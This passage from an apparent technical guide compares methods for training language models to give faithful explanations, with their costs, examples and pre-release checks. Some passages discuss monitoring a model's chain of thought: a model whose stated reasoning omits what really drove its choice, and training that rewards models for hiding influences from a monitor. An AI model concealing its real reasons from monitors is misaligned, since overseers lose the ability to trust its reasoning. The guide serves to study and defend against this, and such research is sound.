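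Whatever reward a developer chooses, training the reasoning makes it weaker evidence about influences outside the training. If a model has been trained to mention professors and answer keys, it may have learned only which admissions earn a reward, so a chain of thought that mentions neither is weaker evidence that other influences were absent. A developer who trains the reasoning therefore needs tests with kinds of influence that played no part in training. The mathematics experiment with unseen hints is a small example, on one model and one kind of hint. Nobody in these studies tested a model that had a strong incentive to hide something and enough skill to do it well.

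## Comparing costs and choosing a method

The choice between these methods depends mostly on the kind of explanation required and the developer's access to the model. For example, a developer who can only fine-tune a model through a company's interface can't add a penalty to its loss. Only the first method in the table needs marks on individual words, but the methods that train classifiers still need a class label for each text.

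| Method | Needs | Assumes | Main cost | Shown to improve | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human token labels | Annotators, model weights | People mark the words the model should use | Annotation time | Agreement with people, sometimes accuracy on new kinds of text | Highlights match the marks while the model relies on other words |
| Sparsity penalty (selector and predictor) | Model weights | A few words determine the label | Training two models, often with a search over penalties | Certainty about which words the predictor read | Lower accuracy, or a selection that gives away the label |
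| Penalties on outputs and attribution scores | Model weights | Outputs on incomplete texts are meaningful | About three passes per text, repeated for every setting tried | Sufficiency, with little loss of accuracy | The model treats fragments as a special case |
| Fine-tuning on word deletions | Fine-tuning access, output probabilities | One word caused the prediction | One pass per word | One-word explanations | Misses causes that work together, and can lower accuracy |
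| Fine-tuning on prompt edits | Fine-tuning access, an investigator model | Each edit isolates one cause | $1–2 per investigation | Predictions of what an edit would change | Confident explanations that are wrong |
| Rewards for predictive explanations | Prompt edits, control over training, often a simulator | The edits resemble the influences that matter | Many generations per prompt | Disclosure of planted cues | Little transfer to other influences |
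| Training the answer to depend on the reasoning | Model weights, control over training | The task requires written reasoning | Extra passes or modified weight updates | The effect of the reasoning on the answer | The reasoning leaves out a cue that shaped it |

### What 10,000 short texts would cost

Suppose a developer has 10,000 training texts of 20 words each. The rates marked "assumed" are guesses that a developer should replace with their own.

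| Method | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Human token labels | 10,000 texts × 3 annotators (assumed) × 30 seconds (assumed) | 250 hours of work |
| Word deletion | 10,000 texts × (20 deletions + 1 full text) | 210,000 forward passes |
| Output penalties | 10,000 texts × 3 versions of each | 30,000 passes per epoch (one run through the data) |
| Reward training | 10,000 prompts × 16 explanations (assumed) | 160,000 generations per pass over the data |
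| Prompt-edit investigations | 10,000 investigations × $1–2, one per text (assumed) | $10,000–20,000 |
| The same with a cheaper investigator | Less than a tenth of the price | Under $1,000–2,000 |

The annotation time is the least certain of these figures. Workers hired by DeYoung and colleagues took 21 minutes on average to mark passages of 800 to 1,500 tokens, or roughly 17 to 32 seconds per 20 words. Joshi and colleagues measured 110 seconds per sentence, which would raise the total from 250 hours to 917. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, the labels would cost between $3,750 and $13,750. Experts cost more. DeYoung and colleagues paid medical professionals about $13 for a document that took 31 minutes, or $25 an hour. They paid the other workers $1.50 for each 21-minute passage, about $4 an hour, because they hadn't expected the work to take so long. Timing a few dozen texts first would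 prevent such an underestimate.

*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues that marks are worth their price when a developer starts with unlabelled data. For images, it puts the cost at 1.2 cents for a class label and 3.6 cents for marking the important region. With both, the paper's method needed at most a third as many images. But if the developer pays for the label and the mark separately, each image costs 4.8 cents. That is four times the price of a label alone, so a threefold reduction doesn't quite cover the cost. For very small datasets, the reduction was as much as tenfold, and marks would clearly save money. The gains from marking text have been much less reliable.

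Word deletion takes many passes, but none needs gradients. Doi and colleagues used about 30 GPU-hours to build data with their 13-billion-parameter model. If those hours covered the 50,000 tweets for one task, which average 13 words, 210,000 passes would take about nine GPU-hours at the same rate. The method also requires the model's original instruction data, which many developers don't have.

For output penalties, searching over settings takes more compute than applying the penalties. With three epochs (assumed) and the nine combinations of weights that Ghasemi Madani and Minervini tried, 30,000 passes become 810,000, which is still manageable for a small classifier.

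Cheah and colleagues generated 96,000 explanations in about 60 hours on one consumer graphics card, so generating 160,000 for reward training would take about 100 hours at the same rate. But half of the insertions in the training data have to be influential, and the table leaves out the work of finding them. If one insertion in ten changes the answer (an assumed rate), finding 5,000 influential ones requires running the model on about 50,000 changed questions. At the 1.4% rate that Siegel and colleagues measured on ComVE, it requires about 357,000, though each needs only a short answer. Inserting opinions that recommend an answer should require fewer runs than inserting random words, provided the opinions sway the model more often.

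Rewriting misleading reasoning requires far fewer generations than sampling sixteen explanations per question. With 10,000 questions, the model generates 20,000 texts per round, because it reasons about each question with and without the cue. If a fifth of the cued texts mislead the simulator, a typical rate according to Hase and Potts, the rewrites add another 2,000. Their small experiment cost $6.25 for 800 training questions, so 10,000 might cost about $80. Fewer may be enough, since their main experiments used at most 1,000 training questions per dataset.

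The price of prompt-edit investigations needs the most qualification because it depends on discounts for reread text and leaves out the target model's responses. The training data of Karvonen and colleagues cost $0.90 per investigation, of which $0.70 paid for the investigator's experiments. For the test data, discounts on text that the investigator rereads at every step reduced the cost of the experiments from about $2.60 to $0.96. With five to eight edits and ten responses to each, 10,000 investigations require 500,000 to 800,000 responses from the target model.

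The cheaper investigator, Qwen3.5-397B, processed about two thirds as much text as Opus, so most of the saving must come from a lower price per token. Karvonen and colleagues don't itemise Qwen's cost, because it depends on how a developer runs the model. A more basic problem is that their system, *CHIVE*, discards prompts of fewer than 400 characters because the behaviour they produce is usually too generic to be worth explaining. A 20-word text has only about 120 characters, so the $10,000 to $20,000 would make sense for longer conversations but not for this job.

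### A moderation classifier that must show highlights

Suppose a forum uses a classifier to flag abusive comments and has to highlight the offending words in each one. The developer has the model's weights and a class label for every comment. If only moderators see the highlights, words marked by human annotators are a sensible training target. But if commenters also see the highlights and can edit their comments, the highlights have to show which words the classifier relied on.

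FRESH is a good method to try first, because the classifier that makes the prediction never receives the words outside the highlight. But comments are short, and FRESH lost accuracy on single film sentences. The developer could therefore train versions that keep 20%, 40% and 60% of the text and compare their accuracy. The commenter learns very little from a highlight that covers most of the comment, so if accuracy is acceptable only at 60%, a classifier that receives the whole comment is probably better. The developer would train it with random masking and add output penalties only if its highlights were still poor.

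Most comments on a forum are harmless, so any output penalty should use the real class frequencies as its target. "Harmless" is also probably the classifier's default answer, which needs no evidence, so the forum should show highlights only on flagged comments.

Deletion tests are unusually realistic here, since a commenter may well delete the highlighted words and post the rest. If the classifier still flags the rest, the highlight was incomplete. The developer can run this test on every flagged comment and keep adding words to the highlight until the classifier no longer flags what remains. With FRESH, the test has to include the selection step, because deleting words can change which of the others FRESH selects.

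### An assistant that explains single decisions

Suppose an insurance company uses a commercial model to recommend whether to pay claims, and an employee asks why it recommended rejecting one. The developer can fine-tune the model through the provider's interface but doesn't have the weights.

An experiment may answer the question without any training. Another model could read the claim and suggest five possible causes, and a program could make five edited versions of the claim, each with one cause removed. The assistant would then decide ten times on each edited version and ten times on the original, for a total of 60 short responses. The staff member could see which edits changed the decision and how often. One pass of reward training on 10,000 prompts takes 160,000 generations, enough for almost 2,700 such experiments, and the trained explanations could still be wrong.

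This works only if the real cause is among the suggestions. Karvonen and colleagues found some evidence that language models are good at suggesting causes. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 descriptions of four odd behaviours that other researchers had explained with a tool for reading a model's internal activations. For each behaviour, both models named the cause among their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts.

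Models are worse at judging which cause applies. When Karvonen and colleagues asked Opus 4.8 why another model had agreed with a user about a personal dispute, Opus cited the user's opinion every time, even when it had made no difference. Opus did better, though far from perfectly, when asked whether the answer would change without the opinion. The program should therefore run the edits instead of asking a model which cause is most plausible.

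Training makes more sense when explanations must appear immediately or when there are too many decisions to rerun. The developer should first test the untrained model's explanations, because *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that such explanations already help observers predict decisions about structured records. If they aren't good enough, the developer should list the influences that matter for claims, such as the claimant's age or an opinion in the adjuster's notes, and measure their effects by editing real claims. A fine-tuned copy can then learn to predict those effects while the original model keeps making the decisions.

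### A reasoning model whose chain of thought a monitor reads

A company might use reinforcement learning to train a model to reason, and use a second model to monitor the first model's chain of thought for signs of cheating. Unless the company has a specific influence in mind, the cautious choice is to leave the reasoning ungraded, plant cues in a test set, and record how many the monitor catches.

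If that test shows that the model's explanations omit a particular influence on its answers, such as leaked answers or the user's opinion, Hase and Potts's method is a cheap way to address this. Their simulator usually predicts without reasoning first, so a monitor that does the same can keep up with the model. The company should save a copy of the model before this training so it can later compare how the two versions reason about the same prompts.

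The training doesn't remove the influence, so although a monitor can now detect flattery, for example, the user still receives the flattering answer. The company has to decide what to do with flagged responses. It could remove the user's opinion from the prompt and run the model again. Penalising the model for flagged responses would reward it for hiding the influence again.

Some influences will not occur to anyone in advance. When Karvonen and colleagues ran *CHIVE* on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, one prompt asked the model to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. The reason given in its chain of thought was that the show had been a big hit, but the show was also first on the list. After the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. A monitor reading the original reasoning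 would have no reason to suspect that the order of the list mattered. Fifty such investigations would cost about $100 per release, excluding the model's own responses, and could show the company which influences its planted cues miss.

If the company also wants the answers to depend on the written reasoning, it has to change the reinforcement learning itself, for example with CoT Gradient.

### Checks before release

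The checks below start with the cheapest. A failure early in the list makes the later scores hard to interpret.

1. **Task accuracy before and after training.** With 2,000 test questions and an accuracy of about 80%, a drop of more than 2.5 points is unlikely to be chance. The 22-point drop on headlines after Doi and colleagues taught their larger model to name the decisive word is clearly a bad result. The versions that learned to redact or rewrite headlines stayed at 81% to 82%, so a developer should test each explanation format separately. It is also worth testing a task that wasn't part of the training. Hase and Potts trained a model on science questions and then gave it harder ones from another collection, where its accuracy was 90.2% before training and 90.1% afterwards. Cheah and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so anyone who uses their method should.

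2. **Influence, measured again on the trained model.** The developer reruns a few hundred insertions or edits and compares the explanations with the new results. It is a bad sign if the explanations fit the old labels better than the new ones, or if cues now change more answers than before. A penalty on changes in behaviour can help to prevent this. Karvonen and colleagues applied one to just 1% of their training samples, and the remaining change was about as small as the change from storing a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16.

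3. **Random words as a control.** For highlights, it is a bad sign if training raises the scores of random selections almost as much as those of the real highlights. For written explanations, the equivalent is to give the simulator an explanation that belongs to a different input. If its accuracy improves just as much, the explanations contain general information about the task but little about the individual decision.

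4. **A type of intervention that the training never used.** New wordings of a familiar cue are not enough. A bad result looks like that of Llama-3.1-8B, which learned to disclose the influence of opinions but improved only a little on random words. Such a model may still be useful, but the developer should tell users which influences its explanations cover.

5. **The length of the explanations.** A large change in either direction can raise a score without making the explanations more informative, so it is a reason to read some of them. In one of Cheah and colleagues' examples, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the model has to say what Remy will want to do next. Inserting the word "tutorially" into one option makes the model switch to another, that Remy needs to make sure the directions are accurate. After training, one model's explanation is nearly twice as long as before and goes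 through all the options, so it mentions "tutorially" and earns the full reward. Yet it also claims that Remy would *not* worry about accuracy, which contradicts the model's own answer.

6. **A strong simulator as well as a weak one.** The five simulators that Karvonen and colleagues used ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, and the trained explanations helped the weakest but misled the strongest. A developer who tested only a weak simulator would have released that model.
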